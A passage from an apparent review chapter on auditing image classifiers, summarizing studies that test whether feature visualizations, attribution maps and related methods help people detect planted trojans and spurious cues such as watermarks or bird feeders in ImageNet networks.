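Researchers can check whether feature visualizations reveal a planted cue by computer or by asking people. A computer can measure whether images made from the altered network differ from those made from normal networks. This takes little effort but shows only that something is unusual. Asking people to name the cue is closer to what an auditor has to do.

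### Telling altered networks from normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, and compared them with 24 altered ones. Four of the altered networks learned from training sets in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. Another six contained trojans triggered by small pixel patterns.

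The study covered four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualization, the caricature. A caricature exaggerates whatever one layer of the network detected in a photograph x. It is an image x′ synthesized to maximize the dot product a(x′)·a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activations for x.

Let z be the picture a method produces from the altered network and one photograph, and z₁ to z₁₂ the pictures it produces from the normal networks and the same photograph. The anomaly score is

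A = (average distance from z to z₁, …, z₁₂) / (average distance between two of z₁, …, z₁₂)

If the normal networks' pictures are 0.40 apart on average and the altered network's picture is 0.50 from them on average, the score is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. The division is necessary because even identically trained networks give somewhat different pictures. Denain and Steinhardt measured distance with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another network and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity.

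They averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs and flagged a network if its average exceeded that of every normal network. In a second test, they took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 with the cue added, and checked whether the photographs with the cue had higher anomaly scores. The AUROC in the table is the same measure as the AUC in the hip fracture study. With 80 photographs, an AUROC between 40% and 60% is indistinguishable from chance.

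| Method | Networks with printed numbers flagged (of 4) | Networks with trojans flagged (of 6) | AUROC for printed numbers on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 82%, 77%, 85%, 42% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 72%, 77%, 80%, 69% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 53%, 55%, 53%, 53% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 51%, 70%, 64%, 57% |
| Caricatures (range over seven layers) | 1 | 6 | 42–57%, 43–55%, 40–57%, 39–77% |

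Flagging one of the four networks is close to what chance would produce. If the four had been normal, each of the 16 networks would have been equally likely to score highest, so at least one of the four would have been flagged 25% of the time. The flagged network was probably the one trained with a number on every image. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell substantially, so a standard accuracy test would have revealed a problem.

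The 50 photographs in the first test carried no printed numbers, so there was no reason to expect numbers in their caricatures. That test measured whether learning the cue had changed how the network represents ordinary photographs. The second test was fairer to caricatures because the number was in the photograph. They still did no better than chance for the three networks trained with the number on only some of their images. The 77% for the fourth network came from a single layer, and it fell to 55% and 50% when Denain and Steinhardt computed LPIPS with two other networks.

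Integrated gradients, which sums the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the photograph, did much better on both tests, except for the network trained with a number on every image. This exception surprised Denain and Steinhardt. One possible reason is that the network was never trained on an image without a number, so its behavior on ordinary photographs may have been as unusual as its behavior on numbered ones.

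Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so failing one is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, while passing means little. The normal networks were unusually alike, and the second test required only recognizing images with the cue, whereas an auditor would have to think of such images first. But LPIPS compares whole images, so a faint digit in the corner of a caricature might hardly change the distance, although a person could read it. They also looked at some of the pictures themselves, and those from a normal network looked very similar to those from the network with 30% exposure.

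These results apply to caricatures, not to feature visualization in general. Denain and Steinhardt left methods that need no input photograph, such as class visualizations, for future work. In ImageNet, "backpack" is class 414. If a network relies on printed class numbers, a printed "414" should directly raise its backpack score, so a visualization of that class might show the digits even though the caricatures revealed nothing.

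### Twelve trojans and a thousand participants

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could identify planted cues from class visualizations. They planted 12 trojans in one ResNet-50. Four were triggered by a patch, a small picture such as a smiley emoji, anywhere in the image. Four were triggered by a style applied to the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans. The last four were triggered by a natural feature, an object already in the photograph, such as a fork. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class.

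The researchers then tried to recover the triggers with nine methods that synthesize or search for features. Four of these were feature visualizations of either the logit of the wrong class or ten neurons from the penultimate layer, made with either the Fourier parameterization or a pattern network (CPPN). For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one method and chose which of eight possible triggers they resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods.

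The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the right trigger using three of the visualizations, the most successful single method (robust feature-level adversaries), and all nine methods together. The second column gives the percentage of images on which the trigger produced the wrong class.

| Trigger and wrong class | Trigger works | Class, Fourier | Class, CPPN | Neurons, CPPN | Feature-level adversaries | All nine |
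|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patches** | | | | | | |
| Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 96 | 12 | 97 | 31 | 62 | 70 |
| Clownfish → albatross | 93 | 19 | 75 | 64 | 93 | 73 |
| Green star on a wallet → orangutan | 98 | 11 | 73 | 19 | 37 | 55 |
| Strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 35 |
| **Styles** | | | | | | |
| Jaguar → vizsla (a dog) | 98 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| Elephant skin → ice cream | 100 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
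| Jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler | 96 | 14 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 7 |
| **Natural features** | | | | | | |
| Fork → cicada | 31 | 10 | 83 | 39 | 98 | 88 |
| Apple → bucket | 39 | 4 | 69 | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Sandwich → cellphone | 37 | 11 | 25 | 29 | 99 | 96 |
| Donut → spoonbill | 43 | 17 | 4 | 17 | 61 | 45 |
| **Average** | | 12 | 37 | 24 | 47 | 49 |

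The other averages were 12% for neurons with the Fourier parameterization, 18% for TABOR (a security method for recovering trojans), 30% for adversarial patches, 39% for SNAFUE and 42% for a second version of the feature-level adversaries. Participants averaged below 50% with every single method.

Class visualizations made with a pattern network revealed some trojans. At least 69% of participants identified the smiley emoji, the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the apple. With the Fourier parameterization, they did no better than guessing. The classifier and the class were the same in both cases, so whether participants could recognize the trigger depended on how the image was represented. An auditor who tried only the Fourier version could have concluded that the classifier was clean. Casper and colleagues used one software library for all the visualizations, so other Fourier implementations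 might do better.

Some of the lowest scores are below chance. Only 1% of participants identified the strawberry from the pattern-network visualizations. If all 100 had guessed at random, the chance of so few right answers would be about 2 in 100,000, so the visualizations must have misled participants by showing something that resembled a wrong answer. This may be because the strawberry turns only a red wolf into a goose, and an ascent that starts from noise has no wolf to put it on, although 73% of participants identified the green star, which works only on wallets.

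High scores can also be misleading. With TABOR, 45% of participants identified the jellybeans, although its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right answer more than the other answers.

### Why neurons and combinations helped less

Visualizing ten neurons in the penultimate layer helped participants less than visualizing the class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons also show much that is unrelated to the trigger. Some visualization runs also failed and produced grey images.

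How they chose the neurons may be another reason. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the class's logit most on average. Doubling the activation r_j raises the logit by w_cj·r_j, where w_cj is the neuron's weight for the class. A neuron that responds only to the smiley emoji has an activation near zero on photographs without one, so this rule would not select it, however large its weight. An auditor looking for an unknown cue would face the same problem, because a rare cue may act through neurons other than those that matter most on ordinary photographs.

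When people saw the pictures from all nine methods at once, their average score was 49%, which is not significantly better than the score with the best single method. For the smiley emoji, the extra pictures lowered the score from 97% to 70%. Choosing the most successful method for each trojan would give an average of 72%, but that choice requires already knowing the trigger.

Casper and colleagues still recommend using several methods, since each imposes a different prior and it is hard to predict which will succeed. This seems right for generating suspicions, but users then need some way to test each one, which the survey participants did not have.

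### Optimizing a patch on real photographs

The most successful methods in the survey search for image content that changes the network's classification when added to a photograph of something else, rather than for images that most strongly activate a unit.

The simplest version is an adversarial patch. An optimizer starts with a small square of random pixels and adjusts it until pasting it onto many different photographs, at random places and with random distortions, makes the network assign them the chosen wrong class. Robust feature-level adversaries use the same objective, but the optimizer adjusts the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patch tends to look like an object. A second version of this method retrains the generator, which can then produce many different patches for the same class.

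This objective avoids one of the failures of activation maximization, which shows only the object for the earlier score o + 0.9w(1 − o). On a photograph without the object, pasting in the watermark raises the score by 0.9 and pasting in the object raises it by 1, so optimization would still produce the object without a further constraint. Penalizing patches that resemble the class makes the watermark the best patch.

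SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) replaces the synthesized patches with real ones. Casper and colleagues give three reasons for this. Synthesized features are hard to describe, they may affect the network through details people cannot see, and real failures often involve unusual combinations of ordinary things. The method works as follows:

1. Make ten feature-level adversaries for the target class.
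2. Run them and 265,457 small natural images through the network, and record the penultimate activations of each.
3. Give more weight to the adversaries that fooled the network best, and to the neurons that responded consistently to them. A neuron's weight is 1 − σ/μ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of its activations over the ten, or zero if σ is larger than μ.
4. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the adversaries, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.
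5. Paste each of the 300 onto 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

The last step changes real inputs and measures the output, so it gives direct evidence that the pasted image has an effect. It does not always show which feature of the image causes it. In one case, SNAFUE returned images that shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these could have been responsible.

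SNAFUE can also return only images from the collection it searches. It helped 97% of participants identify the apple and 96% the sandwich, but only 4% the green star. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one in its ten results for only two of the four.

They also used SNAFUE on an ImageNet network without planted cues and found, for instance, that pasting a cat into an image of an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a carton. They attribute this to bias in the dataset. The method worked less well between unrelated classes. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs.

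### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to beat the 49%. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* set two challenges: to help people identify the 12 known trojans with a new method, and to guess four secret natural-feature triggers in the same network by any means. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported that Yun and colleagues won the first challenge and set a record with an improved version of the feature-level adversaries.

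The four secret triggers were a spoon (which the network labelled "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). They worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

| Entry | How it looks for the trigger | Secret triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | Retrains a generator to make patches that fool the network without resembling the wrong class | 4 | None |
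| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Measures how sensitive the class's score is to each of a long list of words | 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Visualizes the class with very weak priors and a diversity term | 3 | Christmas tree |
| FEUD (Moore and colleagues) | Synthesizes a patch, describes it in words, and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 | Basket |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | As above | 1 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

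Prototype Generation is the most relevant entry because it is a form of class visualization. Its developers identified three of the four triggers from its results. Feature visualization can therefore expose planted cues to experts who know that a cue exists and is an everyday object.

Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojans behind the class's own stronger features, so they maximized a cosine similarity instead, though the tendency was still visible in their results. They expect that reliably capturing a trojan among many natural features would take larger batches of images and careful tuning, which may make the method hard to use at scale. Natural cues could be hidden in the same way if they affect a class's score less than its core features do.

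The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for words that the altered network was sensitive to but an ordinary ImageNet network was not. RFLA-Gen2 used differences between the two networks' predictions. The comparison works for trojans because the clean network never learned them. It would probably fail for a spurious correlation in ImageNet itself, since another network trained on ImageNet would likely learn it too. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score has the same limitation because it measures only how a network differs from those that count as normal.

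Some of the guesses scored as wrong may also have been partly right. Boxing gloves and punching bags are used together, so the network may well rely on gloves to recognize a punching bag. The competition could not credit such a guess, because the organizers knew the right answer only for the cues they had planted.

According to the competition report by Casper and colleagues, methods now exist that help people find every patch and natural-feature trojan in the benchmark, but the style trojans remained hard to find. Either current methods cannot show style trojans, or people cannot recognize them in the output.

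### When people do not know what to look for

Participants in the trojan survey knew that the pictures resembled something, and the right answer was among the options they were shown. An auditor usually has neither advantage. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues show how much this matters, although they did not include feature visualization. The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They then tested three kinds of explanation, with and without knowledge of the cue.

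Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the input image contained it, but they often did so even for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely a normal network's map matched a map that marks only the tag. They used a similarity score that is nearly 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The scores were 0.46 to 0.61 for hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog photographs.

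TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user supplies. It could reveal reliance on the tag or the stripes if the user thought to test for them. The scores for other concepts did not differ detectably between normal and altered networks, so a user could not tell from them that a concept was missing from the list. The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked more images with the cue highly when the input also had the cue, but a user would again need to know what to look for to notice this. Attribution maps and TCAV detected the blurred background poorly even when the researchers tested for it.

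To imitate a user who does not know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps that normal and altered networks produced for images without the cue. They conclude that attribution maps would not alert such a user, but the evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. The similarity between maps from two normal networks is missing, so it is unclear whether the differences came from the cue or from ordinary variation, which Denain and Steinhardt's division corrects for.

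The 200-person study mentioned earlier is more direct. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Altered network, no warning | Altered network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
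| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned about possible cues and used TCAV rejected the altered network. Without a warning, the medians for attribution maps and TCAV were one point lower for the altered network than for the normal one. This difference may reflect vague unease, but a median of 3 does not amount to rejection.

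Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, using images that contained the patch triggers, and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location. Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat a simple edge detector. In Denain and Steinhardt's study, attribution methods separated images with trojan triggers from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 94%. The two results are compatible, because a map can change noticeably when a trigger is present without marking its location precisely.

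### Are trojans too unlike natural cues?

The trojan experiments test artificial links, such as one between smiley emojis and bullfrogs, so a method might miss them and still find the cues that networks learn by themselves. Casper and colleagues accept that their benchmark is only one source of evidence and do not claim that failing it proves a method useless. But they point out that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and class, which should make the trojan much easier to find than a real bug. The competition report likewise calls the benchmark a "basic sanity check".

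Their own results only partly support this reply. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, yet every method failed on them. Feature-level adversaries helped 98% of participants identify the fork, one of the natural features, but those features worked on only 31% to 43% of images. Across these types, the form of the cue mattered more than the strength of the link, so a strongly linked trojan is not necessarily easier to find than a weaker natural cue of a different form.

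The planted cues were not unusually rare in their classes. The smiley emoji was on about one training image in 3,000, or roughly 430 of ImageNet's 1.3 million. "Bullfrog" has about 1,300 photographs of its own, so about a quarter of the images with that label carried the emoji, which is too many for rarity to explain why a method would miss it.

In one respect, trojans may be harder to find than natural cues. The emoji appears on images that have no bullfrog in them, so the network learns to predict "bullfrog" from either the frog or the emoji, and a visualization may show only the frog. A natural cue usually appears together with the object, as the arm did with the dumbbell, so a visualization may show both. A method that fails on trojans could therefore still show some natural cues.

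In another respect, trojans are much easier to recognize than natural cues. Anyone who sees a fork in a picture of a cicada knows that it doesn't belong there, whereas grass under a lawn mower looks normal. The survey also made recognition easier by listing the possible answers. Its success rates therefore probably overestimate how often people would recognize natural cues that look as if they belong, even when a visualization shows them clearly.

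The failures on styles may be the most relevant to real cues, such as a scanner's trace in an X-ray. Like the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, a style has no outline that a person could point to and name. In both studies, such cues were the hardest to detect, although the methods and networks were different.

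## Searches of trained ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have also searched for cues that ImageNet classifiers learned on their own, and have found hundreds. These searches are the best evidence that synthesized images can help, although the researchers always had real photographs as well.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi searched an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because visualizations of robust networks are easier to read. For each class, they chose the five penultimate neurons with the highest importance:

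importance of neuron j for class c = w_cj × (average of r_j over the training images that the network assigns to c)

Here r_j is the neuron's activation and w_cj is its weight for the class, as in the logit formula. Earlier work had chosen neurons by how well they predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi did not use this method because a network that uses a cue to classify every image correctly makes no mistakes.

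For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images that excited it most among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw a heatmap of where the neuron responded in each image, and a copy of each image altered by gradient ascent to excite the neuron more. The altered copies could clarify ambiguous heatmaps. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided.

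The study covered 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron, five for each of 232 classes. The workers judged 160 of these pairs, from 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. The neurons ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so examining lower-ranked neurons would probably have revealed more spurious cues.

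To test reliance, Singla and Feizi switched to an ordinary ResNet-50. For each neuron they took the 65 training images of the class that excited it most, about 5% of the class. They used the neuron's heatmap as a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, and added random noise z where the mask was high:

x_noisy = x + 0.25 · (m × z)

They judged this noise mild enough to leave the content of the image intact. It still reduced accuracy sharply for some classes:

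| Class | Spurious feature | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Other keys | 46 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 42 |
| Plate | Food | 32 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 22 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 22 |

Noise anywhere in an image might confuse a network, so the effect of noise on spurious regions has to be compared with its effect on core regions. For "drake" (a male duck), noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This difference is hard to explain unless the network used the water.

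"Drake" is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This count is lenient because a class with two spurious neurons and three core ones has six spurious-core pairs, any of which can qualify it. Across all classes, noise on spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as noise on core regions did. The 65 images also show the cue at its most prominent, so the drops in accuracy would probably be smaller over a whole class.

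### Neural PCA

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for directions in the activations instead of single neurons. They looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class when the object is absent.

Their method, class-wise neural PCA, starts from the contributions that the penultimate neurons make to a class's logit. Write p_j = w_cj·r_j for the contribution of neuron j, so that

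S_c = p₁ + p₂ + … + b_c

Each training image of the class gives a list p of 2,048 contributions. Let p̄ be the average list for the class. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, each of length 1, ordered by how much the lists vary along them. Together these directions can express any list:

p − p̄ = ⟨p − p̄, v₁⟩·v₁ + ⟨p − p̄, v₂⟩·v₂ + …

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Adding up the entries on both sides then splits the logit into one part per direction:

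S_c = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …, where α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨p − p̄, v_l⟩

The number α_l measures how much component l raises or lowers an image's logit, compared with the class average.

The watermark in the earlier example raised 200 activations by 0.1 each, with a weight of 0.1 on each. It adds only 0.01 to each neuron's contribution, but 2 to the logit. If 15% of the class's photographs carry it, its average contribution through any one neuron is 0.0015, far too little to bring that neuron into the top five. But the 200 contributions rise and fall together, so their variance along the direction that combines them equally is 200 times the variance in any one neuron. If nothing else varies along that direction, a single component captures the whole effect, with α = 1.7 for photographs with the watermark and −0.3 for those without.

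To visualize a component, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniform gray image g and search for the change δ that maximizes α_l(g + δ). They limit the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to 30, which is about 20 brightness levels out of 256 when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. Unlike the altered copies in Salient ImageNet, which started from photographs that might already show the cue, these images start blank and involve no image generator, so anything recognizable in them comes from the network. The method needs a robust network because an ordinary one would produce only noise.

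For one component of the class "hummingbird", the result was a bird feeder with no bird.

There were too many components to inspect by hand, with 2,048 for each of 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore visualized the 128 components with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose pictures received the highest probability for that class from the network. A machine learning researcher looked at each picture beside the five training photographs with the highest α and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mostly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs showed it too, and the heatmaps mainly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

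### Why components found cues that neurons missed

An extended version of Salient ImageNet that covers all 1,000 classes lists more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but uses weaker criteria. It lists none for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later tested, including "hummingbird", "koala", "freight car" and "dumbbell". A 2015 visualization of the "dumbbell" class included an arm.

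The two searches used different networks, and one examined ten components per class while the other examined five neurons. For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed five components per class on Singla and Feizi's network. They report that the components covered more varied groups of photographs and revealed more spurious features than the neurons did, even by the weaker criteria.

The neurons often duplicated one another. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top photographs. For "groom", four had very similar ones, yet workers labelled three of those neurons spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. The PCA components overlapped much less because PCA makes them perpendicular. ResNet-50 also has only 2,048 penultimate neurons for 1,000 classes, so the same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another, whereas each PCA component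 belongs to a single class.

PCA captures only what varies within a class. If a share f of the photographs carry a cue of fixed strength, the variance it causes is proportional to f(1 − f), which is 0.128 for a cue in 15% of the photographs, 0.020 for one in 98% and 0.010 for one in 1%. A watermark on every photograph causes no variance, and its effect becomes part of the constant. The average contribution that Singla and Feizi used would be largest for such a watermark, so the two rankings complement each other.

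### Photographs with the cue and without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues then checked whether real photographs of the cue alone would make a classifier predict the class. They chose 100 spurious components, each from a different class, and used α to rank photographs from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million. For each component they collected 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the cue but not the object. The 7,500 photographs form a dataset called Spurious ImageNet.

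They scored classifiers on it with an AUC for each class, which measures how well the class probability separates test photographs of the class from photographs of the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1. Some of the averages over the 100 classes were:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used for the search) | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
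| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, such as flags, have their own classes in it, which probably explains part of the improvement.

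A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, but it labelled 71% of the quill-free photographs as quills (76% in one of the paper's captions). It labelled all of the puck-free photographs as pucks. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the model never learned the puck itself, because hockey players fill the training photographs and the puck is tiny or out of sight.

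These percentages do not show how often classifiers mistake handwriting in general for a quill. The dataset includes a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers, the robust one and three ordinary ones, had already assigned it to the class. This filter lowers the scores of those four in particular. Every photograph was therefore misclassified by at least one ordinary classifier, so the dataset cannot show what share of the robust network's cues carries over to ordinary networks. The other 222 components did not go through this test.

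In a small but more informative check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of buildings and canals, and of US flags, without using any network to filter them. The robust network labelled six of the feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the building and canal photographs "gondola" and seven of the flag photographs "flagpole".

Some of these errors are less serious because ImageNet has no class for bird feeders. A classifier has to assign every picture to one of its 1,000 classes, and "hummingbird" may be the least bad label for a feeder. The error is more serious for the photographs that show bees on a feeder, which the four classifiers also labelled "hummingbird" although "bee" was available. Classifiers also labelled many fountains as fireboats, apparently because of the water jets.

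The photographs also leave some doubt about which cue is responsible. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so many of the top photographs for that component showed red flowers instead. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the component may respond to both.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested the components with SpuFix, an intervention on the network that subtracts a spurious component's α from the logit whenever α is positive. In the robust network, this raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On the 30 unfiltered photographs, wrong answers fell from 21 to 7. The components therefore account for much of the cues' effect in that network.

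Applying SpuFix to another network involves finding the direction in that network's activations that varies most closely with the robust network's component. The gains were much smaller, for example from 0.803 to 0.819 for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet. This may be because ordinary networks also use these cues through directions that have no counterpart in the robust network.

SpuFix would remove little of the effect of a cue that appears in nearly every photograph of a class. If a watermark that adds 2 to the logit is on 98% of the class's photographs, α is only 0.04 when the watermark is present, and the rest of its effect is in the constant.

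### Sparse decision layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number of neurons that people have to look at. They kept a network's penultimate activations and trained a new final layer on them, with a penalty on its weights w:

penalty = λ · [ (1 − a)/2 · (sum of w²) + a · (sum of |w|) ]

The second term drives most of the weights to exactly zero, so an ImageNet classifier could use 20 to 30 neurons per class instead of 2,048. In an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

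They also measured how much of the accuracy comes from the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class:

| Network and final layer | All neurons | Only the top ten | Only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary, sparse layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust, original layer | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Robust, sparse layer | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

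With its original layer, the robust network did better without its top ten neurons by weight than with only those ten. Salient ImageNet examined only five neurons per class in a similar robust network. It ranked them by average contribution instead of weight, but it probably still left much of that network's behaviour unexamined.

Wong and colleagues searched ImageNet classifiers for spurious cues by showing crowd workers real photographs, not synthesized images. Each worker saw photographs that strongly excited the same neuron, drawn from two classes to reduce confounding within a class. The worker described what the photographs had in common and said whether the shared feature belonged to the object or its surroundings. Workers could identify a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the original layer.

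The researchers then edited some photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse classifier's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". In some cases, the prediction of the network with the original layer changed too. Wong and colleagues present these as examples and give no success rate.

The researchers did use synthesized images to study mistakes. Setting a single neuron to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse classifier's errors. For these errors, workers who did not know the classes saw the misclassified photograph and visualizations of the top neuron for the wrong class and the top neuron for the right class. In 71% of cases they said the pattern from the wrong class's neuron was present in the photograph, compared with 17% when the researchers substituted a random neuron.

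This shows that people can often match a visualization to a photograph that triggered an error. But a random neuron makes an easy comparison, since most neurons have nothing to do with a given photograph. The workers also started with a photograph the classifier had misclassified, and they did not have to judge whether the pattern was spurious.

### What the synthesized images contributed

In both large searches, people saw synthesized images, photographs and heatmaps together. Neither study repeated the labelling without the synthesized images, so it is unclear how many cues people would have missed. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, people used the altered copies in Salient ImageNet only when the heatmaps were inconclusive. They also say that their own components and the top photographs are in principle enough to identify spurious features.

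They value the visualization because it helps to judge how harmful a cue is. If the network confidently classifies a synthesized feeder as "hummingbird", the feeder alone can be enough for that prediction, at least in one artificial image. A photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder cannot show this because it contains both. They also reduced 128 components per class to ten before any human inspection, using only the network's responses to the visualizations.

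The conditions were also much better than in the trojan survey, where participants saw feature visualizations without photographs or heatmaps. The labelers here examined a robust network, and Neuhaus and colleagues gave them feature-space directions specific to one class. The researchers also tested a cue with real photographs before counting it as harmful. It is not clear which of these differences matters most, but someone who visualizes single neurons of an ordinary network has none of these advantages.

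### Cues that a robust network cannot show

A search of a robust network can miss faint cues. Singla and Feizi's network learned to resist image changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, a change of length 3 shifts every value by about two brightness levels out of 256. A scanner could leave a trace that faint, and it could affect an ordinary network's answer enough to determine it. If robust training succeeds, the network ignores the trace, so no visualization of that network will show it. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues without a definite location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

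The opposite error is also possible, because a robust network may rely on cues that an ordinary one ignores. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three vision transformers with the same architecture and found that the training method influenced how strongly they relied on features outside the annotated object. Finding a cue in one network therefore suggests that another may use it, but only a test on the second network can confirm this.

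Nobody has a complete list of the spurious cues in ImageNet, so the number these searches missed is unknown. The class "quill" suggests that even a class with a known cue may have others. Neuhaus and colleagues tested handwriting for this class, while the visualizations of Wong and colleagues seem to show a glass bottle in the background.

The overlap between the two large searches gives a rough estimate of how many ImageNet classes have spurious features. The extended Salient ImageNet lists a spurious feature for 54 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. If it finds 54% of affected classes in general, then about 660 classes are affected in all, since it lists 357. This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may favour cues that only they found, which would make 660 too high. But both searches used the penultimate layer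 of a robust ResNet-50 and probably miss some of the same features, which would make it too low.

### The same classes in newer studies

*Corner Cases* (2025) later confirmed some of these classes by another method. It removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and measured how often a ConvNeXt-Base classifier still gave the original class. It lists "potter's wheel", "gondola" and "snorkel" among the highly spurious classes. Singla and Feizi, Neuhaus and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues had each found a cue for one of these three.

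In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched several versions of CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions, then looked for those that contributed strongly to a prediction but matched no expected concept. They report hundreds of surprising directions, some linked to writing in the image or to quirks of the dataset. Larger versions of CLIP had such problems too. They interpreted each direction using the photographs that activated it most and automatic text labels, not synthesized images.

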